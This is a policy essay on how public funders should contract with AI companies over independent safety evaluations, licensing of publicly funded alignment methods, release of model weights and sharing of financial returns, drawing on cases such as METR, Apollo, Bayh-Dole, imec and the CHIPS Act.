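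Epoch changed the ownership terms for its next benchmark, a collection of unsolved problems launched in July 2026. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that Epoch alone owns the benchmark and will sell the programs that check answers to any buyer. At launch, OpenAI was the only buyer. Epoch AI's *Our funding*, which lists clients and donors, shows that OpenAI also commissioned an audit of the original benchmark's data in 2026. The two organisations still have close ties, but Epoch discloses them, and OpenAI's rivals can buy the same programs.

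### Voluntary access and embedded evaluators

Governments have mostly obtained access by agreement. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Britain's institute had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its June launch that year. But City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reported in 2025 that the British tests were voluntary and that testers had no direct access to weights or training data. The institute's access may have improved since.

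In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of editorial independence. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports and would only redact confidential information.

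The agreements that followed differ a lot.

| Evaluator and developer | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | A narrow review of one chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

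NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* says that customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits to METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the same three as grounds for redaction. The difference matters because an evaluator may still draw conclusions from material it has seen but can't publish.

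Apollo's terms unusually bar it from publishing information based on conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators (Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) but argues that the November agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

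Evaluators also need employees who feel safe speaking to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says his former colleagues are now afraid to talk.

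The companies still choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will fund Faculty's work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Public money could quickly solve the payment problem, but the companies would still decide who gets access, so a public funder should ask for the right to name the evaluators it pays for.

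### Terms to put in the contract

The public funder should sign the access agreement before anyone has results. The agreement should list the model versions, the kind of access, the number of queries and the end date. It should also require the company to keep each version available and unchanged throughout the study. Where that is impossible, as with a live social media feed, the company should log every change that could affect the results and give the log to the researchers. In an emergency, it can make the change first and report it within a few days. With such a log, Guess and colleagues would have known that their comparison group had changed.

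The company should have no veto over publication. It needs time to check for details that could help attackers, and a fixed timetable prevents it from using that check to delay publication indefinitely. Suppose a research team tests a company's safeguard, finds that it fails one time in five, and sends the company a draft on 1 March. The company has 30 days to identify passages it wants removed, and if it doesn't respond, the team can publish. A neutral reviewer rules on any disputed passage within ten days, so the paper can appear by 10 April. If the paper describes a fault that the company hasn't fixed, the reviewer can hold back the technical details for another 60 days, until 9 June, but the failure rate is still published in April.

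The reviewer should accept a redaction only if the passage would help an attacker, identify a user or disclose a genuine trade secret. Trade secrets will cause the most arguments, because the intellectual property a company considers valuable may also show that its model is dangerous. METR and Apollo can tell readers that they disagree with a redaction or that it weakens a conclusion. That is useful, but a reviewer who can see the passage can judge the redaction better than readers who can't. The reviewer needs technical knowledge and no ties to the company, and shouldn't work for the ministry either, since a government that promotes AI may also prefer to keep some findings private. The paper should say how many passages the reviewer removed and whether they affect the conclusions.

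Researchers should register their plans before they receive data, including the outcomes they will measure and the statistical thresholds they will use. They must be free to depart from the plan, as long as they date and explain each change. One of the Meta studies disclosed three dozen changes. The company should also declare whether it has already run a similar analysis and what it found. Otherwise, it could look at the results in private and offer access only for studies it knows will turn out in its favor.

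Every paper should state who paid, who owns the data, who had access to what, and what the company could refuse. Authors leave out company ties often enough that the funder should write this statement itself and publish it when the project starts. No contract should make a co-funder's existence or name confidential. People who contribute problems, data or labour should know before they begin whether there is a co-funder and who it is, and a promise not to train on their work should be in writing. The company can interpret the findings however it likes, but only after the paper is public.

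Companies reasonably worry that an evaluator will reveal their secrets to a rival. Reuters reports that they have discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and stopping evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. A funder can accept the second rule for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would be too strict because few groups are qualified. Having someone watch interviews would defeat their purpose, so the contract should allow private conversations and bar the company from punishing staff for answering questions within the agreed scope.

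Withdrawal of access is the hardest risk to deal with. The contract can guarantee access for a fixed term and let the company end it early only for a serious security breach or a legal order, with the neutral reviewer deciding whether either has occurred. But compensation for early withdrawal won't deter a large company. If eight researchers each cost £90,000 a year and lose a year's work, the bill is £720,000, which a frontier developer might willingly pay to avoid a damaging headline.

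It is safer to obtain as much as possible at the start. The company could place a copy of the model in a secure public computing facility, where researchers can use it but not remove it. Developers will probably refuse to do this with their newest models, but may agree for one that is a year old. For the newest models, the funder can require the company to deliver logs and test results in stages, each before researchers report on that stage. If a company withdraws, the funder should publish the date and the company's stated reason, and consider the withdrawal when that company next offers money or access to any public programme.

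A public funder has some bargaining power because the companies have made public commitments. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that governments and industry should ensure that independent evaluators have funding and sufficient access to frontier models. If a developer insists on approving every publication, the funder can accept limited access for preparatory work, much as SecureBio has done, but it shouldn't present the results as independent. For the main study, it can use open-weight models or the public interface, and say in the paper which company refused and which question went unanswered as a result.

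## Licensing the results so that companies can build on them

A company can read a published paper and still not be allowed to use the method it describes. The university may have patented the method, the code's licence may forbid commercial use, or the method may need software that a co-funder owns. A public funder that wants companies to build on the research it funds has to settle these rights before the project starts, while nobody knows which results will be valuable.

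### Background rights and project results

Background rights cover the intellectual property that a partner owned before the project and brings into it. Project results are what the project produces, including knowledge, code, data, models and inventions. Partners normally keep their background rights, so most arguments are about who gets the results and what counts as a result rather than background.

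Suppose a company co-funding a project contributes its monitoring software, and university researchers build a deception detector that runs only inside that software. Even if the detector is released for free, anyone who wants to use it needs the company's permission to run the software, and the company can refuse its rivals.

Under American law, an invention falls under the federal rules if it was "conceived or first actually reduced to practice" during the funded work. National Law Review's *Government-Funded Inventions and iEdison* points out that the word "or" brings in an idea that a company had before the grant but first got working with public money. The article advises companies with other funds to develop their key technology before they use government money. This is legal, but a co-funder's most valuable technology will often enter the project as background as a result.

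A funder can do little about background once the project is under way. The U.S. Code's *Disposition of rights* lets a grant require a university or small firm to license its other inventions only if the agency head has approved the clause and justified it in writing. To enforce the clause, the agency must also find, after offering a hearing, that others need the invention to put the funded work into practice. The funder should therefore ask each partner at the start to list its background, say which results will depend on it, and promise a licence on stated terms to anyone who needs it to use those results. If a company refuses, the researchers should build on something else.

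### One method under four licences

Suppose a university team spends £2 million of public money developing a method that detects when an AI model is concealing something. The team has a paper, working code and a patent application. A frontier developer co-funded the work. A rival developer, a start-up that sells safety tools and a non-profit evaluator also want to use the method.

Under an open licence, anyone can use, change and sell the method. The licence must cover the patent as well as the code, or a company with permission to copy the code could still infringe the patent by running it. Putting the method in the public domain goes further, because the university gives up all its rights.

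With a non-exclusive licence, the university gives each applicant permission separately and can attach conditions or a price. This arrangement is nearly as open as an open licence if the university publishes standard terms and offers them to everyone, but if it negotiates each deal in private, it can favour the co-funder.

The university could also grant an exclusive licence limited by field and time. For example, the start-up might get the sole right to sell the method to hospitals for three years, while developers could still use it on their own models.

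The last option is joint ownership by the university and the co-funder, and its effect depends on national law. In the United States, each owner can normally use and license a patent without the other's consent. In Britain, each owner can use the patent but needs the other's consent to license it, so a co-funder could veto any licence a British university wanted to grant.

| Licence | Who can use the method | Who can block others | Who improves it |
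|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone | Nobody, though a company may patent its own improvement | Anyone, but they may keep improvements private |
| Non-exclusive, on standard terms | Anyone who accepts the terms | The university, if it changes the terms or refuses to license | Licensees, who must share improvements if the terms say so |
| Exclusive for hospitals for three years, open elsewhere | The start-up in hospitals, anyone elsewhere | The start-up, in hospitals, for three years | Mainly the start-up in hospitals, anyone elsewhere |
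| Joint ownership under British rules | The university and the co-funder | Either owner | The two owners, since others can't count on a licence |

The case for an exclusive licence is that someone has to pay to turn research into a product. Suppose it costs £3 million to make the method work in hospitals. A sole seller would earn £5 million from it before that cost, but two competing sellers would earn only £2 million each. No company that expects a competitor will spend £3 million to earn £2 million, so under an open licence the hospital product may never exist.

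This argument doesn't apply to a frontier developer that wants to use the method on its own models. If the method costs £3 million to install and saves the developer £5 million, the developer will install it whether or not its rivals do the same. An exclusive licence would only let the developer keep the method from its rivals. The best default for alignment research is therefore an open licence, with a short exclusive right for a particular product if a company can show that nobody would develop it otherwise.

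A badly written exclusive licence can outlast the business it was meant to help. Crowell & Moring's *What University Licensors Should Learn From TexasLDPC v. Broadcom* (2026) describes a start-up with an exclusive licence to patents from Texas A&M University. After years of trying to commercialise the technology, the start-up ran out of money and turned entirely to suing other companies for infringement. Its licence was supposed to end if it "ceased its business operations", but an American appeals court ruled that suing counted as a business operation because the contract treated enforcement as one. The court also let the start-up sue without the university. A public funder should require exclusive licences to include a binding clause that ends the licence when the company stops developing or selling the technology.

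### Bayh-Dole and the power nobody has used

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and companies keep the patents on inventions they make with US federal money. A university reports each invention to the agency that funded it and then has two years to decide whether to keep ownership. If it keeps ownership, it must apply for a patent and state in the application that the government supported the work. It must also give small businesses preference when it licenses the invention, unless it finds after a reasonable inquiry that this isn't feasible.

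The U.S. Code allows an agency to depart from this arrangement in "exceptional circumstances", if restricting the recipient's ownership would better serve the aims of the act. The agency has to send the Commerce Department an analysis justifying its decision. An American programme could try this route to make its alignment methods open to everyone, but it would have to do so in the original grant.

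The government keeps a free, permanent, worldwide licence to use each invention, and the licence also covers people working on the government's behalf. National Law Review's *IP Due Diligence in Government-Funded Industries* gives the example of a University of South Florida patent on genetically modified mice for Alzheimer's research. Another laboratory bred and distributed the mice with the government's authorisation. The university sued the government and lost in 2024 because federal money had supported its research. Similarly, an American safety agency could hire a contractor to run a patented deception test without paying the patent's owner, but the contractor would need its own licence to sell that test to private customers.

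The act also gives agencies march-in rights, which let them force open a patent that its owner isn't using well. Under the U.S. Code's *March-in rights*, an agency can require the owner or an exclusive licensee to license the invention to someone else on reasonable terms. If they refuse, it can grant the licence itself. According to GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, an agency needs one of four grounds:

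- The owner isn't taking effective steps to bring the invention into practical use.
- The owner or licensee isn't meeting a health or safety need.
- They aren't meeting a federal requirement for public use.
- They have broken, or never obtained, a required agreement to manufacture in the United States.

GAO reported in February 2026 that no agency had ever used its march-in rights. Agencies had received about a dozen requests to do so, mostly to lower the price of drugs or other medical technologies, and had declined them all. Several concerned Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that could cost an uninsured patient $178,000 a year and was based partly on federally funded research at the University of California. The health department answered in 2023 that the drug was widely available. It also doubted that march-in would lower the price, given how long the proceedings would take and how little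 time the patents had left.

In December 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes the government-wide rules, proposed letting agencies consider a product's price when deciding whether to march in. About 91% of nearly 52,000 public comments supported the idea, but every university that commented opposed it. Opponents feared that companies would be less willing to license and invest in university inventions. Two years later the institute had no date for finishing the guidance because the agencies couldn't agree.

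The clearest recent threat to march in, which did not involve a drug, came in August 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Harvard that the government planned to march in on its patents and accused the university of breaching its obligations to taxpayers, according to IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents* (2025). The Bayh-Dole Coalition responded that oversight must follow the law and apply evenly. In March 2025, the coalition had asked the Trump administration to reverse the proposal on prices, but the American Institute of Physics reported after Lutnick's letter that the administration had not rescinded it.

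Defenders of march-in rights told GAO that the rights are useful as leverage. That is plausible but hard to check, because when a company issues a licence to avoid a march-in, there is no march-in to record. Agencies can also claim ownership of an invention that a recipient fails to report. National Law Review's *iEdison* mentions one public case in which a contractor signed its patent over to the government, but says that correcting the records in good faith usually settles the matter.

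A public funder elsewhere would do better with a condition that takes effect automatically. For example, an exclusive licence could become non-exclusive if the company has not put the method on the market within 18 months. No minister would then have to start a long proceeding against a company that may also be a co-funder.

A bigger problem for AI is that march-in rights apply only to patented inventions. Copyright protects code and papers, which fall under a different rule in the eCFR, the US government's online collection of regulations. The recipient can hold the copyright, while the agency may use the work for federal purposes, authorise others to do so and require a copy in a public repository. A rival company gets no general right to put the code in its product. Under two grant programmes for small businesses, the government must keep properly marked source code confidential for up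 to 20 years. A funder that copied Bayh-Dole for AI could therefore force a company to license its patent on a method while the useful code remained unavailable to others.

### Horizon Europe and imec

Horizon Europe relies less on government intervention and more on rights that project partners have against each other. Each partner owns the results it produces, and partners jointly own results when their contributions can't be separated. During the project, partners can use one another's results and background free of charge where they need them for their own tasks. A partner that needs them to exploit its own results can request access on fair and reasonable terms, normally until a year after the project ends. A partner that wants to restrict access to its background must say so before signing.

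These rules would let the university in the earlier example insist on a licence for the company's monitoring software, but they would not help a rival developer outside the project. EU institutions can use the results free of charge for policy work, but other outsiders have to negotiate with the owner. Access rights therefore prevent partners from obstructing one another but do not make the results public, and a co-funder that joins as a partner gets a right its competitors lack. An AI programme that adopted these rules would need to add a licence for everyone else.

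Horizon Europe handles joint ownership better than British patent law does. Unless the owners agree otherwise, each can grant non-exclusive licences to outsiders after giving the others 45 days' notice and fair compensation, so a co-funder can't block such a licence.

For decades, the Belgian research centre imec has persuaded competing chip companies to share results. Companies pay to join a programme and send engineers to work with imec staff on manufacturing problems still years from a product. All members can use the general results, and imec keeps enough rights to build on them in later programmes with new members. A company can keep the results of work specific to its own products. If ten companies pay €5 million each, every member can use €50 million of research without revealing its chip designs.

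Imec's approach works because chip companies compete on products but share many manufacturing problems. Frontier developers are similar in that each needs ways to detect deception. Imec's results are available only to companies that pay, which is a sensible way to fund better chips. In alignment research, however, the developer that refuses to join may be the one whose models most need the method. A public funder can separate shared work from company-specific work, as imec does, but it should open the shared part to non-members as well.

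### Paying for results that nobody can own

Companies have sometimes paid for research knowing that their rivals would get the results for free. In 1999 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, and ten large drug companies formed the SNP Consortium to find common single-letter differences in human DNA, which researchers use as markers to look for genes linked to disease. Other firms were trying to patent such markers, and drug companies might have had to pay many owners before they could begin their own research.

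The consortium set out to find 300,000 markers and published well over a million in public databases. It also filed patent applications, which it did not intend to turn into patents, to prove when it had found each marker and prevent anyone else from claiming it.

The drug companies split the cost of the map, although the economics of public goods predicts that each would wait for the others to pay. Each company's share was small, and every month of delay gave other firms time to file patents. The companies also expected to make their money from drugs, so they gave up little by sharing the map. A public funder is most likely to find companies willing to pay for open results when those companies face a similar threat from patents. For instance, developers might jointly fund an open standard for safety testing if they feared that one firm would otherwise patent the standard and charge them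 all.

The Structural Genomics Consortium, which started in 2003 with laboratories in Oxford and Toronto, works out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins that matter in disease and publishes them without patents. Its funders have included the Wellcome Trust, Canadian public bodies and drug companies such as GSK. The companies don't own the structures, but they can help decide which proteins the scientists study first. Members nominate proteins for a common list of targets, and the consortium keeps each company's nominations confidential so that competitors can't infer its plans.

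Nominations let companies mildly steer the research agenda. If six companies and two public funders each nominate 50 proteins, the companies choose three-quarters of the list, and a protein linked to a disease with no profitable market may have to wait. The harm is limited because a company that nominates a protein can't influence what shape it turns out to have, and everyone can use the result. In AI safety, a company could nominate tests that it expects its own model to pass or a rival's to fail. Confidential nominations would hide this, so an AI programme should publish them like any other company suggestion.

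Both consortia show that some companies will pay for research without owning the results, which is useful to know when a co-funder says that exclusive rights are unavoidable. They don't prove that open results lead to better products than patented ones, because nobody ran the same programme both ways.

### Papers, code, tests and model weights

Papers and code are the easiest AI outputs to license. The funder can require open publication of both, except for dangerous details already exempted in its publication terms. In most countries, publishing a method also stops anyone from later patenting it, though a company can still patent an improvement. Code also needs a maintenance budget, because a free program that no longer runs is of little use to a small company.

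Test questions are different because they can end up in training data once they are public, and then they lose their value. The public funder should own the questions, publish some samples and explain how it wrote the rest. It can then run the full test for any developer on the same terms and release old questions as it replaces them. Above all, no company that co-funds the test should own the questions or see the answers, the way OpenAI did with most of FrontierMath.

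A model's weights are the hardest case, since nobody can recall them after an open release. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but a criminal won't obey it, and anyone with the weights can try to remove the model's safety training. The risk depends on the model. A general model that can help someone plan a cyberattack may not be safe to release. A small detector that only flags suspicious answers may be safe, although an attacker could use it to practise evading detection.

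### CFG's three stages of release

In CFG's blueprint, Petropoulos and colleagues propose three ways for their laboratory to release its most advanced models, depending on how dangerous each model is. At first it would publish the weights, so that start-ups could build on models they couldn't afford to train. When a model became too dangerous for that, qualified companies would get the weights in exchange for funding the laboratory's programmes. If a model posed extreme security risks, the laboratory would keep the weights and let customers use the model only through its own service.

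The earlier CFG paper supports this gradual approach. Juijn and colleagues cited a 2024 US government report, which found that the evidence did not yet justify substantial restrictions on open weights or permanently ruling such restrictions out. Models have become much more capable since then, so the report can't settle whether a laboratory should publish its weights today. Juijn and colleagues also suggested that if companies release open models near the frontier, the laboratory should build on those instead of duplicating them. The original developer's licence would then become a background right and could limit what the laboratory may release.

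The second stage could easily recreate capture. Suppose the laboratory asks for €50 million a year in programme funding in return for a model's weights. A company with €100 billion in revenue would pay 0.05% of it, while a start-up with €20 million in revenue couldn't pay. If three large companies signed up, they would be the only firms with the weights and would also fund €150 million of research a year. Small companies could still use the model through services that the licensees sell, as the blueprint envisages, but they would then depend on possible competitors.

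In CFG's favour, the companies' early influence would be modest, because €150 million would be less than a tenth of the laboratory's planned annual spending outside data centres. The plan also doesn't limit the number of licensees. The danger would grow after the first three years, when the initial public money runs out.

The second stage also gives the laboratory a financial reason to call a model dangerous. It earns nothing from weights it gives away, but in this example it would earn €150 million a year if it judged the weights too risky to publish. CFG would leave major release decisions to the member countries' board, with advice from independent experts. This helps, but the same countries would have to replace the lost income if the board chose an open release.

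The laboratory could fix most of this by separating security checks from payments. An independent body would check whether a company can protect the weights, and every company that passed would get the same non-exclusive licence at a published price that smaller firms can afford. Payments would go into the general budget and give companies no say over programmes. The laboratory should also write down the danger thresholds before it knows how much a particular model could earn. CFG already proposes thresholds as part of its safety framework.

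The third stage protects against capture better than the second, even though it is more restrictive, because a public service can offer the same model at the same price to a start-up and a technology giant. But the laboratory must then run a reliable commercial service, and outside researchers can't inspect the weights unless the laboratory lets them run their own code on its machines. In its funding chapter, CFG prefers licensing to serving customers directly, so the laboratory might stay in the second stage longer than it should.

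### Do open results mostly help the largest companies?

Critics of open licences argue that the largest companies benefit most because they have the computers, engineers and customers to use publicly funded research. This is often true in absolute terms. If an open method cuts the cost of safety testing by 10%, a company that spends £500 million on testing saves £50 million, while a start-up that spends £1 million saves £100,000.

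But closing the results would probably make the imbalance worse. A large company can buy a licence, hire the researchers or develop a similar method itself, while most start-ups can do none of these. In the example, both companies save the same share of their costs, so the open licence has not made the start-up less competitive on testing. Exclusive rights might help one start-up, but they would keep the method from all the others, and a large company could later buy that start-up.

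The objection is stronger when a method is free to copy but expensive to use. If adapting it takes £5 million of engineering, the large company saves ten times that in a year, while the start-up would need 50 years of savings to recover the cost. An open licence alone then mainly helps large companies. The funder can pay for a version that runs on ordinary rented machines, with clear documentation and help for smaller users. This does more for small companies than Bayh-Dole's preference for them in licensing, because a small company with a licence would still have to pay engineers to adapt the method.

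Some funders would instead use a share-alike licence, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to publish the changes. This stops a company from selling a closed version of public code. It does little about a developer that improves the method for internal use, because the developer distributes nothing. Stricter versions also cover software that customers use over the internet, but they may deter the companies the funder wants to reach.

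How much the objection matters depends on what the research is for. If the public pays for a better coding assistant and the largest companies take most of the profit, taxpayers can reasonably ask for a share. But the public benefits when the largest developers use an alignment method, because their models have the most users and a failure could do the most harm. A licence that kept the method from those developers to help smaller competitors would defeat the purpose of the research.

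## Sharing the financial and other returns

If a public programme publishes its results under an open licence, the companies that use them can make money without paying anything back. Whether the public should get a share of that money is an old dispute in innovation policy.

The economist Mariana Mazzucato is the best-known advocate of sharing the returns. In *The Entrepreneurial State* she argues that governments often pay for the riskiest early research, while companies collect most of the profit once the risk has gone. Juijn and colleagues link to her book where they praise Apple for turning public technology into the smartphone, but the same history supports her complaint. A private investor who had paid for GPS or the touch screen would have expected a share of Apple's profits. Investors also need their successes to cover their failures, whereas a grant returns nothing to the funder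 even when the project succeeds. If one in ten £10 million projects succeeds, that one has to return £100 million for the investor to break even.

The usual reply is that the public already gets its share. A company that earns £200 million in profit in Britain pays £50 million in corporation tax at the main rate of 25%, which the government collects without negotiating a contract. Its staff pay income tax, its customers get a better product, and its rivals learn from its work. On this view, asking for more would bring in little money and drive good partners away.

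The tax argument is weak if the company pays its taxes elsewhere, as a foreign developer using British research might. The argument about wider benefits depends on the licence. The public gets those benefits if everyone can use the results, but if one company gets exclusive rights, the public gives some of them up and has a much better claim to payment.

Asking for a financial return on alignment research could deter developers from using it. Suppose a product earns £500 million and a publicly funded method would make it safer. A 4% royalty would cost the developer £20 million, while most of the benefit would go to other people, so the developer would probably leave the method out. Financial returns make more sense for applied work, as in the earlier hospital example, where a company gets something its competitors don't.

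### Royalties

The Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency, gives start-ups grants that they repay only if the funded project earns revenue. According to the agency, a company pays 3–5% of its annual revenue until it has repaid the grant with interest. The scheme works like a loan that the agency writes off when a project fails. The agency can't cover its losses on failed projects with returns from successful ones, because even a company that sells a thousand times the value of its grant repays only the grant and interest.

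The terms change if the company sells its know-how abroad. A start-up that had received a $2 million grant would owe at least $2 million plus interest, less any royalties already paid. It could owe at most six times the grant plus interest, or three times if the buyer promises to keep the research jobs in Israel for three years. The median repayment by start-ups for such transfers between 2005 and 2024 was less than 1.5 times the grant, according to the authority's own figures.

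An AI programme could borrow this idea and charge more when the public loses some other benefit. A company might owe nothing while it licenses an invention to everyone on standard terms, but owe three times the grant if it takes the invention private.

The Israeli rules are also a possible model for dividing income when several parties have paid for the research. When a company licenses funded know-how abroad but keeps ownership, the authority takes a percentage of the licence income equal to the percentage of the related research costs that the grant covered, up to the same cap of six times the grant. If the public paid £100 million of a £125 million project and a licence brought in £10 million, the public would get £8 million.

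The BIRD Foundation funds joint projects between American and Israeli companies. Under its *BIRD Repayment Models* (2025), companies on standard terms pay 5% of gross sales until they have repaid the award, and the amount due rises to as much as 150% of the award from the fifth year. The royalty covers derivatives of the funded product, and the contract defines the product by what it does rather than by the technology inside it. Otherwise, an AI company could avoid the royalty by retraining its model and calling it a new product.

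It is harder to say how much of a general AI model's revenue comes from one funded method. If the method is one of 50 improvements in a chatbot that earns £5 billion, a 4% share would be £200 million if calculated on all the revenue, or £4 million if calculated on a fiftieth of it. Neither figure is obviously right, so the contract would have to set a fixed fee or a fixed share in advance.

### Equity

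A government can also take shares. In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share, below the market price. It paid with money it had already promised the company: $5.7 billion in unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip making, and $3.2 billion from a defence programme. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said America should get "the benefit of the bargain" (Fortune, 2025).

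Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that the government's stake was worth as much as $61 billion in 2026 before a sell-off reduced it to about $41 billion. Even at the lower value, the government had a paper gain of roughly $32 billion on money it had planned to give away.

But one good investment is weak evidence that the policy works. The government has announced 43 deals involving shares or rights to buy them, worth about $30 billion in total, and most of the portfolio's gain comes from Intel. Analysts told the newspaper that many of the deals use structures whose legal authority is untested. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said that nobody is in charge of the whole portfolio.

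In the new agreement, the government also gave up its share of profits and its right to claw back money from the $2.2 billion in CHIPS grants Intel had already received. A claw-back gives a funder power over what a company does with a grant. As a shareholder, the government has no seat on Intel's board and must vote with the board on most matters, so it can only hope that the share price rises. It kept one condition, a warrant to buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business.

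Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that the administration has often taken stakes in companies in return for money first offered without that condition. A company that has seen a promised grant turn into a share purchase will be warier of the next offer. Taking shares may therefore deter some applicants from future programmes, a loss the share price won't reflect.

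The law firm Covington (2025) told clients that the Commerce Department may also expect shares or a similar return for grants to some semiconductor research projects. Telling applicants this before they apply is at least fairer than changing the terms afterwards.

### A share of profits above a forecast

The original CHIPS terms were more cautious. NIST's *CHIPS Incentives Program*, the funding notice for chip factories, required applicants to forecast their project's cash flows. Officials used the forecast to help decide how large a grant the project needed. A company that received more than $150 million had to share with the government part of any cash flow or return that exceeded its forecast by an agreed margin. NIST did not expect the government's share ever to exceed 75% of the grant, and officials could waive the requirement in exceptional cases.

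Using one forecast to set both the grant and the profit-sharing threshold discourages applicants from misstating their expected profits. An applicant that predicts low profits may get a bigger grant, but it will pass the threshold sooner and owe more. If it predicts high profits instead, it avoids sharing them but has a weaker case for public money. The cap weakens this incentive, because a company that obtains an extra $100 million by being pessimistic will repay at most $75 million of it. Officials therefore still have to check the forecast themselves.

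Intel had been promised about $7.8 billion in CHIPS grants, so a 75% cap would have limited the government's income from profit-sharing to just under $6 billion. The government's shares in Intel gained several times that on paper. If Intel had done only as well as it predicted, the government would have collected nothing from profit-sharing but would still have owned the shares.

A profit share is also the easiest of these returns to avoid. A company can charge a project for office space, management and the use of its other technology until little profit remains. A royalty on sales is harder to avoid, but a company owes it even when it is losing money.

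### What £100 million would earn

Suppose a public funder puts £100 million into developing an AI product with a company. Over ten years the product earns £500 million in sales and £200 million in profit, and then another firm buys the company for £2 billion. A 4% royalty on sales would return £20 million to the funder, a 5% stake in the company would return £100 million, and a half share of any profit above £120 million would return £40 million.

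The table adds a failure and a result ten times better, with sales of £5 billion, profits of £2 billion and a price of £20 billion for the company. The last column applies the Israeli limit to the royalty and the CHIPS limit to the profit share.

| Instrument | Project fails | Result in the example | Ten times better, no cap | Ten times better, with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% royalty on sales | £0 | £20m | £200m | £100m plus interest |
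| 5% of the company | £0 | £100m | £1bn | £1bn (no cap) |
| Half of profits above £120m | £0 | £40m | £940m | £75m |

None of the three makes money in the middle case. The stake returns £100 million, but only after ten years, so at 4% interest it is worth about £68 million at the start. A funder that wants successes to pay for failures needs an uncapped return, and only the shares offered one among these real schemes.

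The return from shares depends on the terms, so the table doesn't show that they are always best. Paying £100 million for 5% values the company at £2 billion from the start, which suits an established firm. For a university spin-out worth £400 million after the investment, the same money would buy 25%. A founder who has given up a quarter of the company may struggle to raise money later, whereas a royalty doesn't change who owns the company.

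The government would also collect tax in every case, and the £50 million due on a £200 million profit is more than either the royalty or the profit share would bring in. If a funder expects only moderate results and the company will pay its taxes at home, a complicated contract may not be worth the legal fees.

### Returns in kind

A company can instead give the public a return in kind by supplying things the programme needs. The NIST notice suggested that chip makers reserve factory capacity for small businesses and universities, at market rates or below. It also suggested that chip makers share process data, lend technical staff, donate equipment or design tools, and release the design kits for older chips under open-source licences. These were mostly suggestions, and the notice said commitments would vary.

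An AI company could offer computing time, access to its models or free use of the finished product by public bodies. If state-run hospitals would have paid £8 million a year for the product, free use saves the taxpayer that amount, and nobody has to work out the company's profits. But the company may raise its price to other customers or neglect the free version, so the contract should require the company to give public users the same updates and support as paying ones.

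A safety programme would gain more from the right to test the company's models for a fixed term than from a small royalty. The funder should value computing time the same way it would value donated credits.

### The NIH pricing clause

Price limits are a more controversial return in kind. People often cite a case involving the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, as proof that such limits drive companies away. The NIH carries out joint projects with drug companies under cooperative research and development agreements.

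In 1989, after public anger over the price of the HIV drug AZT, the NIH's parent agency adopted a policy that the price of a drug licensed from joint research should bear a reasonable relation to the public investment in it and the public's health needs. A company with an exclusive licence might have to supply evidence that its price met this standard. But the agency never set a pricing formula, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Agency Drops Reasonable-Price Rule on Shared-Research Drugs*, and companies threatened to stop working with the government.

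The NIH dropped the clause in April 1995 after a year-long review. Its director, Harold Varmus, said in the announcement that the clause had driven companies away from potentially useful collaborations "without providing an offsetting benefit to the public".

Opponents of price conditions cite the number of agreements, which fell from 42 in 1989 to an average of 32 over the following six years, then jumped to 87 in 1996 and 153 in 1997. James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for cheaper medicines, disputes this reading. *The number of standard and material CRADAs executed by the NIH* (Love, 2021) shows that most of the jump came from a new kind of agreement, mainly for sharing research materials, that the NIH introduced in 1996.

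| Fiscal year | Standard agreements | Materials agreements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 42 | – | 42 |
| 1990–1995, yearly average | 32 | – | 32 |
| 1996 | 44 | 43 | 87 |
| 1997 | 32 | 121 | 153 |
| 1998–2000, yearly average | 42 | 86 | 128 |

Love is right that the total is misleading. The NIH signed 32 standard agreements in 1997, as many as in 1995, when the clause still applied. In 2006 and 2007, long after the clause had ended, the NIH signed fewer than in any year under it.

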